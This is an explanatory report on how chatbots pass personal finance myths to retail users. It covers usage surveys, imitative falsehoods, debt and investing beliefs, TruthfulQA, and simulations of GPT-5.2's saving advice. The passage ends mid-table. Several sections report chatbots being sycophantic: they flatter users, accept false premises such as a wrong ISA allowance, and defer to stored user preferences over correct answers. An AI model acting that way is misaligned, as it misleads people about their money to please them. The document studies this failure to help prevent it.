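# Language models repeating personal finance folklore to retail users

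## What are people asking chatbots about money, and what can go wrong?

Personal finance folklore means widely repeated beliefs about money that are false, out of date, or true only for some people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text in which people repeat these beliefs. The chatbots can then pass them on to retail users, people who manage their own money and are not finance professionals. In the UK, these users seldom have an expert to correct them. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance.

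### How many people ask, and about what

More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT questions about money, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The share of the population that asks any chatbot such questions is much less certain.

The usual estimate is that about half of adults in the US and the UK use AI for help with money. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure, and its own survey of about 1,000 American adults found that 48% had done so in the previous three months. The market-research firm J.D. Power also asked about a three-month period and reported 51% of American consumers in *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025), then 53% of bank customers in *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026). For the UK, Lloyds Banking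 Group put the share at 56% of adults over a year, according to TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI*.

Other surveys give far lower numbers. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK consumers in April 2026, 16% said they currently used AI for at least one personal finance task. Gallup's American figure is 18%, but it covers only people who had sought financial guidance in the past year. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* puts that group at three-quarters of adults, so the share of all adults is nearer 14%. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* reports 25% in March 2026. The lowest estimate is from the Financial Health Network, an American nonprofit, whose report *The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters, shows a rise from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025.

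The higher figures are hard to reconcile with how many people use chatbots at all. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults never use them. If half of all adults had asked about money, nearly every chatbot user would have done so. In J.D. Power's 2025 survey, 51% of respondents said they used AI tools to find information or answer questions at all, and the same share said they had used one for financial advice or information. Loose wording probably explains part of the gap. Asked about "advice or information" from "an AI tool", some respondents may have counted the AI summaries at the top of search results, which six in ten US adults read. Most of those who reported using AI for financial advice or information had tried it only "a couple of times".

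Chat records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but the people who share them may still be unrepresentative. *From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.5 million messages that 6,304 ChatGPT and Gemini users in the US and India sent between August and October 2025. About half of the users had at least one conversation about finance. The users were paid volunteers, and 58% of the Americans were aged 18 to 34, twice that age group's share of the population. The study also counted conversations about ways of earning money as finance. Still, half of adults use chatbots, so half of those users is about a quarter of all adults, which matches Verasight's figure. For the US, a quarter looks like a better estimate than half.

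Saving was the most common topic among people who had asked AI about money in J.D. Power's 2025 survey, at 45%, followed by credit scores or credit cards at 41%. Investing, budgeting and general financial education each drew 36%, tax and cryptocurrency 29% each, retirement planning 22%, and loans or mortgages 20%. British users in the Lloyds survey also asked about investments and debt, and almost four in ten asked about longer-term planning such as pensions, according to Finextra's *28m Brits use AI tools to help manage their money*. In FCA research on people who had recently shopped for a financial product, about a third of those choosing pensions or investments had used AI, as had nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice. People have traditionally gone to an expert for these decisions, and mistakes can be expensive.

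Most users want an explanation or an opinion. Of the FCA's respondents who used AI for personal finance tasks, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% had it suggest what they should do. Bilal and colleagues found that users asked the chatbot to move money, buy something or set up a standing instruction in under 1% of conversations. In Verasight's survey, though, 9% of US adults had made a saving, budgeting or spending decision based on what they learned from AI, and 5% had made a specific investment.

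### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, including web pages, books and forum posts, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to the actual text. The model learns a great deal this way, but this stage of training rewards likely text, which is not always true. If people often write something false, the model may learn to write it too. Researchers call such a statement an imitative falsehood.

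The training text also stops at a cutoff date. The model has not learned about tax changes made after that date, and it may have only weakly learned those made shortly before it, because years of older pages state the previous rule.

Developers then train the model a second time to make it a useful assistant. People or other models compare alternative answers, and the developers adjust the model towards those that score well. This makes answers clearer and more helpful, but it can also make the model agree too readily with the user, a fault known as sycophancy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot assuring someone that an expensive purchase is "a great investment in yourself". Anthropic, which makes Claude, checked conversations in which people sought personal guidance and found sycophantic replies in 18% of those where the user pushed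 back and 9% of the rest. Personal finance made up 11% of the guidance conversations; relationships and spirituality had the highest rates of sycophancy. The company attributes the effect partly to training Claude to be helpful and empathetic. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was less sycophantic across all subjects.

The model works from the user's question and whatever else the chatbot supplies, such as earlier messages or saved notes about the user. People often give few details. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked respondents to describe their finances to an imaginary AI adviser, with any details that might help, the average description ran to 43 words, and only 34% of respondents mentioned a dollar amount. Such details can change the advice, as an example in OpenAI's announcement shows. Asked for a plan "to save a little bit more", ChatGPT without account data suggested ordering fewer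 takeaways, reviewing subscriptions and setting up an automatic transfer on payday. With access to a user's bank and card records, it proposed monthly caps of $450 on dining and $300 on shopping, based on that person's past spending.

A question's wording can mislead the model as well as leave out information it needs. A false-premise question contains a mistake. For example, a British investor might ask "How do I claim my £12,300 capital gains allowance this year?" when the allowance is now much smaller. A good answer corrects the figure first, but a model that has learned to go along with the user may explain how to claim the £12,300.

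Many chatbots can also search the web. Software sends a query to a search engine and gives the model text from the resulting pages before it answers. Search is the main remedy for the cutoff date, but it works only if the chatbot runs a search and finds a current page for the right country. The web also contains plenty of folklore.

A chatbot writes its answer a piece at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different recommendations, and so can one person who asks it twice.

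### Four faults

A false myth is a belief that was never correct. For example, a user asks which fund to buy, and the chatbot picks the one with the best five-year record because it "consistently beats the market". *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) lists the idea that past performance reliably predicts markets among the ten most common financial misconceptions in the research literature, and describes an experiment that tried to correct such beliefs with a chatbot.

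The £12,300 in the question above comes from a rule that was once correct but is now outdated. Until April 2023, UK investors could make that much in capital gains each year free of tax, and the government cut the allowance to £3,000 from April 2024. Answers based on outdated rules are easy to believe because users can find older pages from reputable publishers with the same information.

Rules of thumb cause a different problem, because a rule may suit most people who hear it but not everyone. In one exchange that Choukhmane and colleagues print, GPT-5.2 recommends that a 26-year-old employee keep three to six months of essential expenses in an easily reached account. That is ordinary advice for someone with a steady salary, but a freelance film worker who followed it would run out of money during a nine-month gap between jobs. The chatbot's advice can't account for this unless the user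 mentions the work, either unprompted or in reply to a question.

Product steering means moving a user towards a product for reasons other than the user's interest. For example, a chatbot asked where to keep savings might name a particular bank's account because the bank paid for the placement, or because websites that earn commission from that bank wrote most of the reviews the model learned from. Naming a brand is not steering in itself. Vanguard investment products appeared in 7% of the answers that Choukhmane and colleagues collected, although fewer than 3% of respondents had named any specific fund or share. Vanguard is well known for low fees, so there may have been a good reason to name it, or the model may simply have repeated a familiar name, and the answer alone rarely shows which.

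### Guidance, regulated advice and three kinds of tool

Financial law in many countries separates guidance from regulated advice. Guidance provides information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation, such as by explaining how a pension works or why index funds tend to cost less than funds with a manager picking shares. Regulated advice is a recommendation that only an authorised or registered firm may give, such as telling a particular client to sell one fund and put £20,000 into another. A central duty of the firm is suitability, which means the recommendation must fit the client's whole situation, including age, income, time horizon and need for cash. Clients of authorised firms usually also have recourse, a formal way to complain and be compensated if bad advice causes a loss. The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a regulator's permission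 and those that do not, and the exact tests for it differ by country.

Chatbot users move from one side of this distinction to the other without noticing. A user can start by asking what a bond is and end by asking how much of their savings to put in one. The 61% in the FCA's research who had AI suggest what to do "based on information I provide" were asking for something close to a personal recommendation, whatever its legal status.

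Developers did not build general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini specifically to give financial advice. The FCA explains in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that it does not regulate these chatbots, but many users wrongly think it does.

The FCA says tools built specifically for financial advice would probably fall within its remit. The established example is the robo-adviser, an automated service that typically asks clients a fixed set of questions and then recommends or manages a portfolio. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that robo-advisers, unlike general-purpose models, are optimised to improve household financial decisions. Robo-advisers are also much less flexible in conversation, and people have been slower to adopt them.

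Banks and brokers have begun to offer their own assistants. Lloyds announced one in November 2025 for the 21 million customers of its mobile app. *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant* (Jones, 2025) describes a service that answers questions, gives guidance and refers customers to human experts. Such assistants are provided by regulated firms, and Scottish Widows' *Expert-backed AI earns pension savers' trust* makes this the selling point. It quotes the pension provider's customer chief as saying that support from regulated firms carries "much greater protection for the consumer" than general-purpose AI. Scottish Widows is building assistants itself, so it has an interest in the comparison, and banks also have their own products to sell through their assistants.

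Since May 2026, OpenAI has let some American subscribers connect their bank, card and investment accounts to ChatGPT. The feature supports more than 12,000 institutions, and OpenAI says it does not replace professional financial advice. The company also describes a future in which users go from a credit card recommendation to an application without leaving ChatGPT, through partners such as the software company Intuit. Mills warns that general-purpose tools could come to shape people's financial decisions without clear oversight.

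### Why money is a hard subject for truthfulness

Many financial statements are true in one country but false in another. A British saver pays no UK tax on gains inside an individual savings account (ISA), but an American citizen living in London can open the same account and still owe US tax on the gains. Telling the American that "ISAs are tax-free" could therefore leave them with an unexpected tax bill. Allowances, benefit rules and interest rates also change from year to year, and people seldom mention their country or the tax year when they ask a chatbot a question.

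Other questions can't be answered without knowing the person's circumstances. Whether to put spare cash into a mortgage or a pension depends on the mortgage rate, the person's tax band, any employer contribution and how soon they might need the money. A chatbot can make only true statements and still recommend the wrong option for that person. They may not find out for decades, and even then luck in the markets can make poor advice look good.

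Experts also disagree about how much young people should save. Popular books commonly advise saving a steady share of income from the first pay packet. Life cycle theory is the economic account of how a household should save, spend and invest to keep its living standard steady over a lifetime. It can imply that a young worker with fast-rising pay should save little at first and catch up later. Defenders of the popular rule reply that people who put off saving may never start. The economists' arithmetic is stronger, but the dispute is partly about how people behave, and a chatbot that presents either side as settled fact overstates what is known.

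## Which popular money beliefs are false, and do chatbots repeat them?

Popular beliefs about money fall into three classes that call for different answers. A chatbot should correct a belief that is plainly false. Where experts disagree, it should explain both positions and what each would cost the user. Other beliefs are sound only for some people, so the chatbot needs to know the user's circumstances before endorsing them.

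### Plainly false beliefs

Many Americans think that carrying a balance on a credit card, or leaving part of the bill unpaid from one month to the next, raises their credit score. In a February 2023 survey by U.S. News & World Report, 48% of people believed this, according to myFICO's *Myth Busting*. The company behind the FICO score, which published the article, says that carrying a balance has never helped. Experian, one of the three nationwide American credit bureaus, also calls the belief untrue in *Should You Carry a Credit Card Balance?* The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, agrees and advises people to pay off their cards in full every month in *Credit score myths that might be holding you back*.

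A cardholder who leaves $1,000 unpaid at 22% interest and pays only the interest each month spends about $220 a year for no credit benefit. The unpaid balance may even lower their credit score, which depends partly on credit utilisation, the share of their total credit limit in use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends keeping this share under 30%. The myth that carrying a balance helps a credit score may survive because card companies often report the balance on the monthly statement, even when the customer then pays it in full, so people can easily confuse having a statement balance with leaving one unpaid.

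Credit utilisation also explains why closing an unused card can lower a credit score, although many people expect it to help. Someone who has two cards with $2,000 limits and owes $1,000 on one of them is using 25% of their available credit. If they close the other card, the figure rises to 50%.

One false belief among investors is that actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the shares, tend to earn more than passive index funds, which track the market. *Popular Personal Financial Advice versus the Professors* (Choi, 2022), which compares best-selling finance books with economic theory, cites research finding that the average active fund investing in US shares trails the average passive one by 0.67% a year. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $76,000 at 7% a year, but to about $63,000 at 6.33%. Some active funds do beat the market, but they are hard to choose in advance because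 there is little evidence that past winners keep winning.

### Beliefs that experts dispute

Economists recommend that people with several debts first pay off the one with the highest interest rate, an approach often called the avalanche method. The American author and radio host Dave Ramsey is famous for the alternative, the debt snowball. The borrower makes the minimum payment on every debt and puts all spare money towards the smallest. Once that debt is gone, the borrower moves on to the next smallest.

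Paying extra towards the debt with the highest interest rate saves the most interest. If a borrower has an extra $1,000, one debt at 24% and another at 6%, putting the money towards the 24% debt saves $240 in interest over a year, against $60 for the 6% debt. Choosing the 6% debt because it is smaller therefore costs the borrower $180 in the first year. This cost is lower when the two rates are close, and it is zero when the smallest debt also has the highest rate.

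In a passage that Choi quotes, Ramsey concedes that the mathematics may favour paying the highest-rate debt first, but he defends the snowball because people need "some quick wins" or they will get discouraged. Staying motivated could easily be worth more than $180. A borrower who gives up six months early on a plan to pay an extra $300 a month leaves $1,800 unpaid, which at 24% costs $432 a year in interest. But the argument applies only to people who would give up without an early success, and Ramsey doesn't estimate in that passage how many would. Someone who reliably sticks to a plan does better by paying the highest-rate debt first.

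Economists allow exceptions to the rule of paying off the highest-interest debt first. A borrower who may default might sensibly pay a low-rate loan on a house or car first, because the lender can seize the property. They might also leave a high-interest debt until last if bankruptcy would cancel it more easily than their other debts.

Another disputed belief is that shares become less risky the longer an investor holds them. Popular authors often point out that shares have lost money less often over long periods than over short ones, but the size of a possible loss matters as well as its likelihood. If each year's return is independent of the last, the range of possible outcomes widens over time, and in a standard model with no wages the best proportion of savings to hold in shares doesn't depend on the time horizon. If bad years tend to precede better ones, long-term investors can take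 more risk. Choi's impression is that most financial economists think annual risk falls over longer periods, but he also cites Pastor and Stambaugh, who argue that it rises once investors allow for how little they know about future returns.

### Beliefs that are sound for some people only

"Renting is throwing money away" is good advice for some people and bad advice for others. A tenant's rent buys no share of the home, but much of an owner's spending doesn't either. Someone who buys a $400,000 house with a $320,000 mortgage at 6.5% pays almost $21,000 in interest in the first year, and perhaps another $8,000 in property tax and repairs. If a similar home rents for $2,200 a month, the tenant pays $26,400 that year and can invest the $80,000 that the owner spent on the deposit.

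How long a person stays in a house can determine whether buying is better than renting. If buying and later selling the house costs $32,000 in fees and taxes, that is $16,000 a year for someone who stays two years, but $2,000 a year for someone who stays sixteen. House prices matter too, because the owner gains if they rise and loses if they fall. Buying also forces people to save, since each mortgage payment repays part of the loan. Of the popular books in Choi's survey, 14 say a house is not a great investment and seven say it is.

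A common rule for investors is to subtract their age from 100 and hold that percentage of their portfolio in shares, so a 30-year-old would hold 70%. The rule makes some sense because a young person with a secure job can expect decades of wages, which act rather like steady interest from a bond, so they can take more risk with their savings. But a 30-year-old car worker may be less secure, because they could lose their job in a recession just as share prices fall. And a 30-year-old who needs the money for a house deposit next year should probably keep most of it in cash.

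### Where popular books and economists differ

Choi started with the 50 most popular personal finance books on Goodreads in May 2019 and excluded three that had no advice on the subjects he was studying. He compared the recommendations in the other 47 with the predictions of standard economic models. The table gives his main results, which he acknowledges are somewhat simplified.

| Decision | Usual advice in popular books | Standard economic theory |
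|---|---|---|
| Saving while working | Save 10–15% of income at every age | Save little or nothing when young and much more in midlife |
| Spending in retirement | Keep the real value of savings roughly constant | Spend savings down, or exchange them for a guaranteed income for life |
| Dividends | Prefer shares with high dividends | Avoid high dividends, which US tax law treats less favourably than capital gains |
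| Foreign shares | Hold some, but far less than their share of the world market | Hold them in proportion to the world market |
| Type of fund | Index funds | Index funds |
| Order of debts | Divided between highest rate and smallest balance | Highest rate first |
| Mortgage | Fixed rate | Adjustable rate, unless interest rates are low |

Some of these differences come from mistakes in the books. Authors who favour dividends often treat them as extra money, but a company that pays out $4 a share has $4 a share less, and its share price tends to fall to match. An investor who needs cash can get the same result by selling some shares. Only four books recommend considering Social Security, the US state pension, when choosing how much to save, yet it replaced 64% of final earnings for the typical American who claimed it at 64 to 66 in 2005.

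On other points, Choi thinks popular advice may be more useful than the theory, partly because people can follow it without solving a complicated mathematical problem. "Save 10% of your income" takes seconds to work out, whereas finding the best saving rate for each year of a person's life requires forecasts of their pay, investment returns and lifespan.

Popular authors also allow for limited willpower, which most economic models of saving ignore. Sixteen of the books tell readers to "pay yourself first" by moving a fixed part of each pay packet into savings before spending anything. Seventeen suggest separate pots for different goals, such as emergencies and a child's education. In standard theory it makes no difference which account the money is in, but Choi cites research suggesting that people save more when they link savings to a particular future expense. Popular advice can change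 behaviour. Chopra found that exposure to Ramsey's radio show, which encourages saving, cut households' retail spending by at least 5.4%.

These advantages matter less for some chatbot users than for readers of a book. A chatbot can run calculations that most people couldn't, so a rule's simplicity is a weaker reason to recommend it. Limited willpower is still a good reason, because the user has to carry out the plan. Even so, chatbots often give simple rules. Choukhmane and colleagues found that they recommended fixed withdrawals in retirement, much as popular books do.

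### How models learn to repeat false beliefs

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how readily models repeat popular misconceptions, and introduced the term "imitative falsehood" to distinguish such repetition from an ordinary failure to learn. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Nothing in the training text favors that particular wrong answer. But the largest version of GPT-3 also said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which people often write.

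TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tried them on GPT-3. They removed those it consistently got right, leaving 437, then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. A person judged each answer, counting it as truthful if it contained no false statement, so even "No comment" passed. The researchers scored informativeness separately.

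The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who answered 250 of them with internet access. The researchers chose many of the questions to make GPT-3 fail, so the model's 42% error rate doesn't show how often it was wrong in ordinary use. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth of its size. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions. This supports the idea that they had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly, although the researchers couldn't rule out that the questions exploited other weaknesses.

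Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was a less promising remedy than training them to do something other than imitate web text. Developers have since done a lot of that kind of training. The researchers later added results for newer models, some of which had learned from human feedback or could search the web. These models did better but still scored well below humans.

TruthfulQA became a standard test, and developers often report scores on it in their technical papers, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark of false answers. High scores have become harder to interpret because the questions and answers have been online since 2021, and newer models may have seen them in training. The original multiple-choice version was also flawed, because a simple set of rules could score almost 80% without seeing the questions. Models scored about the same on the creators'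 corrected version, so they had probably not been exploiting the flaw.

A model that does well on general misconceptions may do less well on money. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extended TruthfulQA to other languages, found that models handled questions about universal facts better than questions whose answers depend on the time or the context, and the answers to many money questions depend on both.

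### How agreeing with the user produces the same error

A chatbot may correct a false belief when asked about it directly, but go along with it when a user assumes it is true. If a user asks, "Does carrying a balance raise my credit score?", the chatbot only has to give the facts. If the user instead writes, "I leave $1,000 on my card every month to build my credit. Should I leave more?", a good answer has to contradict the user. A chatbot whose training rewarded agreeable replies may suggest an amount instead. ChatGPT and Copilot both accepted a false premise of this kind when Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance. The actual allowance was £20,000.

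Information about a user's preferences may sway models more than the user's open disagreement does. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents on financial tasks, which they carried out in several steps with some independence. Their performance fell only slightly or moderately when users disputed the correct answer, but most models failed when given information about the user's preferences that contradicted it. These tasks were not conversations about household money, so the results may not apply to ordinary chatbots. If they do, a saved note such as "prefers shares that pay dividends" could influence later answers without the user repeating the belief.

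A chatbot's agreement with the user is harder to spot when the belief is disputed. The chatbot may tell a user who likes the debt snowball that quick wins are important, and tell one who likes the avalanche method that interest is what counts. Neither answer is false, but each repeats the user's own opinion and leaves out what the other method offers.

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief even without agreeing with it. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* reports an experiment in which Ross, So and Lo asked American workers to rate ten common misconceptions and explain why they found their highest-rated one convincing. Some participants then heard from a chatbot instructed to discuss the belief neutrally. Afterwards, 27.6% of them believed it more strongly by at least five points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task and about 20% of those who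 only wrote down their reasons. The researchers suggest that when a chatbot discusses a belief without challenging it, people take this as a sign that the belief is reasonable.

A chatbot instructed to change the person's mind did much better, reducing belief in the misconception by about 49 points compared with the unrelated task. People were also no more likely to end up believing it more strongly. In a separate study, the effect was still present ten days later among the participants who came back. The 49-point figure may be somewhat too high because, in this group only, the researchers removed people who sent too few relevant messages, and those people may have been the hardest to persuade. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, this one also had instructions that named the false belief and included finance professors' arguments against it.

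### What happens when people test chatbots on money myths

Few researchers have tested chatbots on specific money myths, and the existing tests don't support an estimate of how often current models repeat them. The closest test is in another part of *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, where the researchers paired each of the ten misconceptions, such as "Zero-commission trades means that trading is costless", with a correct statement. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate its agreement with each statement five times. On average, the model agreed with several of the misconceptions, and on some subjects it switched between agreeing and disagreeing between attempts.

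This shows that GPT-4o's ratings of some common myths were unstable, but it is weak evidence about the answers users get today. The model is now old, and five attempts per statement are very few. A rating also reveals less than a full answer would. For example, one of the ten misconceptions is that all S&P 500 index funds are interchangeable. In a conversation, a chatbot might give a good answer by explaining that the funds hold the same shares but charge different fees. If asked only for a number, it might give a positive rating because the statement is partly right.

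Older quiz results also suggest that models get some financial facts wrong. *Can AI Help with Your Personal Finances?* (2024) gave ten models a quiz about FICO credit scores, and they scored between 50% and 90%. Quizzes cover more than myths, though, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily repeat one.

Journalists have tested newer models with open questions, and the answers on card debt mostly contradict the folklore. In Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did*, a user who owed $1,200 on a credit card asked for a monthly budget. ChatGPT said to "kill the credit card balance fast", and Claude also advised paying it down. Money (2025), an American personal finance magazine, asked ChatGPT how to raise a credit score quickly. It recommended using less than 10% of the available credit, the opposite of what the balance myth implies. The magazine's reviewer criticized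 the answer for omitting the importance of paying on time.

When Which? tested five free AI tools in 2026, tips for paying off debt were among the best answers. But some tools cited Reddit threads, YouTube videos and an Instagram clip in answers to other questions. Anyone can post on these sites, so a chatbot that searches the web may repeat folklore it finds there, even if its training alone would have produced the right answer.

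*When Empathy Misses the Goal*, a benchmark published in October 2026, includes an example of a user who wants to buy cryptocurrency while owing $12,000 at 24% interest. The model answer corrects this plan by pointing out that the debt costs $2,880 a year and that paying it off is equivalent to a guaranteed 24% return. The correction is useful, but the answer goes too far in calling the plan "effectively a guaranteed loss", since cryptocurrency could rise by more than 24%. It also recommends paying the highest-rate debt first without mentioning the case for paying small debts first. The example shows what the benchmark rewards but doesn't measure how often chatbots reply this way.

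Human reviewers can hold the same beliefs as the people they are trying to protect. In Money's test, the graders faulted the chatbots' retirement answers for omitting the benefits of dividend-paying shares, which they said let retirees limit withdrawals from their accounts. By the economists' reasoning, leaving dividends out was closer to economic theory than the graders' criticism was, because a retiree is equally well off before tax whether they take a $4 dividend or sell $4 of shares. The graders' advice could still suit some retirees, who may find it easier to spend dividends than to sell shares.

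## Do chatbots fit advice to the user or fall back on rules of thumb?

Chatbots adjust financial advice to the user, but they respond strongly to a few details and fill in much of the rest with rules of thumb. How much this matters depends on what the user would have done otherwise, and on whether the details they don't use should have changed the answer.

### What would happen to someone who always followed the advice

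Choukhmane and colleagues simulated people who follow a chatbot's financial advice every year from age 22 until they die. They first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an imaginary AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. The researchers kept the messages of 952 people and dropped the rest because they looked AI-written or were too vague.

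They then simulated 1,000 workers using a computer model of American pay, job losses, taxes and investment returns. Each year, the program gave every worker a new message from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with the worker's own. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, replied in up to 200 words, and a smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts. The program then applied that year's pay changes, job losses and market returns.

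In one example, the worker was 26, earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved. The message came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without using up savings. GPT-5.2 suggested investing perhaps 15–25% of pay and opening a separate account for fun. The smaller model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, including $12,445 in share funds. Another reader could have picked different figures from the same range, but the main results were similar when the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for exact amounts.

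Following the advice would move most people closer to what life cycle theory recommends. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, and almost all had more than $10,000 by age 30. They held about 65% of their wealth in shares on average, mostly through diversified funds, and the percentage fell after about age 45, as the theory recommends. A single year of advice would raise the proportion of respondents who own shares by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

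GPT-5.2 also responded sensibly to people's worries. When a message mentioned inflation or a possible recession, it recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income and holding slightly less in shares. When a message mentioned financial hardship, it recommended saving about 10 points less.

This comparison favours the chatbot because the simulated people always follow advice and the real people don't. Someone who perfectly followed a popular finance book for 40 years would also own shares and have an emergency fund. The simulation therefore shows that the advice is broadly sound, but not that asking a chatbot makes people richer.

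### Where rules of thumb take over

GPT-5.2 often recommended round numbers. 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and 34% of its recommended saving amounts were multiples of $5,000. Rounding usually does little harm. If someone earning $60,000 should ideally save 12%, advice to save 10% leaves them $1,200 a year short, which is small compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of their future pay.

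GPT-5.2's advice on retirement is more costly if the theory is right. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less, in line with the popular "4% rule" for making retirement savings last. In the economists' model, almost nobody withdraws so little. A retiree with $500,000 who takes 4% has $20,000 to spend, compared with $30,000 at 6%, and may die with much of the money unspent. Some retirees have good reasons to be cautious, such as wanting to leave money to their children or fearing a large care bill. White reports in *AI Financial Advice May Be More Dangerous Than You Think* that many financial advisers have lowered the percentage they recommend because people are living longer. But few of the survey respondents mentioned leaving an inheritance, so GPT-5.2 was generally not responding to a stated wish to leave one.

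The advice before retirement was also unusually thrifty. To reproduce it in their model, Choukhmane and colleagues had to assume that people value spending next year 3.4% more than the same spending this year, whereas economists normally assume that people prefer to spend sooner. One defence of the advice is that people tend to save less than an adviser suggests, so a high target may bring them closer to the right amount.

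The clearest fault was in GPT-5.2's advice to simulated workers who lost their jobs. Their income fell by roughly half, and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion. In the economists' model, spending barely falls, because people draw on their savings until they find work. For example, someone who spends $4,000 a month and receives $2,000 in unemployment benefits and other income could cover the difference for 15 months with $30,000 in savings. Some cuts are prudent because nobody knows how long a job search will take, but halving all spending at once is severe for someone with that much cash.

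GPT-5.2 mentioned emergency funds or other easily accessible money in 84% of its replies, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned them. It advised nearly everyone to build a reserve, but made little use of that reserve in an emergency. The advice after a job loss was almost the same when the researchers added the missing figures to the messages, so people's failure to mention their savings doesn't explain this.

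GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, which means buying or selling investments to restore the intended mix. If an investor has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and share prices rise by 50%, shares then make up 69% of the portfolio. Returning to 60% would mean moving $12,000 into bonds. GPT-5.2 tended to give advice on where to put new savings and leave existing investments alone. As a result, the simulated portfolios drifted with the market almost one-for-one, about twice as much as researchers have found in real households' portfolios.

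Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Terra, and found the same strengths and faults. The exact percentages may differ for the newer models now in use, but the similarity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra suggests that an ordinary upgrade doesn't remove these tendencies.

### How the wording of a question changes the advice

A more detailed prompt improves some of this advice. The researchers told GPT-5.2 the worker's age, income, savings and investments, and what to assume about taxes and returns. They also asked it to act as a professional adviser trained in portfolio theory and life cycle planning. The model then gave fewer round numbers, recommended that retirees spend more of their savings, and suggested a smaller and shorter cut in spending after a job loss, but it still let portfolios drift.

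The instructions seem to have mattered more than the extra facts. When the researchers kept people's own wording, added the missing facts and asked for exact amounts, the share of saving rates that were round numbers fell from 31% to 19%. But 92% of withdrawals were still 4% or less, and spending still dropped just as sharply after a job loss. The improvement from the full message is also partly circular, since a model told to use life cycle planning will give answers closer to life cycle theory. Few users would think to write such a message, though a developer could add similar instructions to every conversation about money.

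Ordinary differences in wording can also add up over a lifetime. The researchers reran the simulation using messages from one group of people at a time, while keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong led to $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than messages from people who got them all right, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended that they hold less in shares. Messages from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice led to $100,000 (5.7%) less than messages from those who had, because the model recommended that they save less. Women's messages led to $60,000 (4.1%) less than men's, mainly because of smaller shareholdings.

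Advice that leaves someone with less wealth at 60 isn't always worse, because holding fewer shares reduces risk and saving less leaves more to spend when young. GPT-5.2 generally recommended more saving than the theory supports, so people without AI experience may have received the better advice on saving.

### How much depends on one answer about risk

A chatbot can mention a client's age, debts and children in its explanation and still choose the same portfolio it would have chosen without those details. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested which details change the recommendation. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, family, investment timeline and willingness to take risk. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4) then divided each client's money among products from a list of 20, ranging from savings accounts to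 cryptocurrency.

For each type of investment, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the chatbot's recommendation from the client's details. They then measured how much the predictions relied on each detail, giving every detail a weight so that the weights added up to one. Squaring the weights and adding the squares gives a score that Ross and Lo call feature concentration:

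feature concentration = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²

If one detail has a weight of 0.8 and two others have 0.1 each, feature concentration is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. Three equal weights give 0.33, and a recommendation that depends on a single detail gives 1. Feature concentration is only meaningful when the statistical model predicts the recommendations well. The model explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, which is enough for the measure to be meaningful, and feature concentration was 0.78.

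The client's stated risk tolerance accounted for nearly all of that 0.78. The models recommended shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. The table shows the weight on risk tolerance for each model, with and without web search.

| Model | Shares, no search | Shares, with search | Bonds, no search | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
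| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
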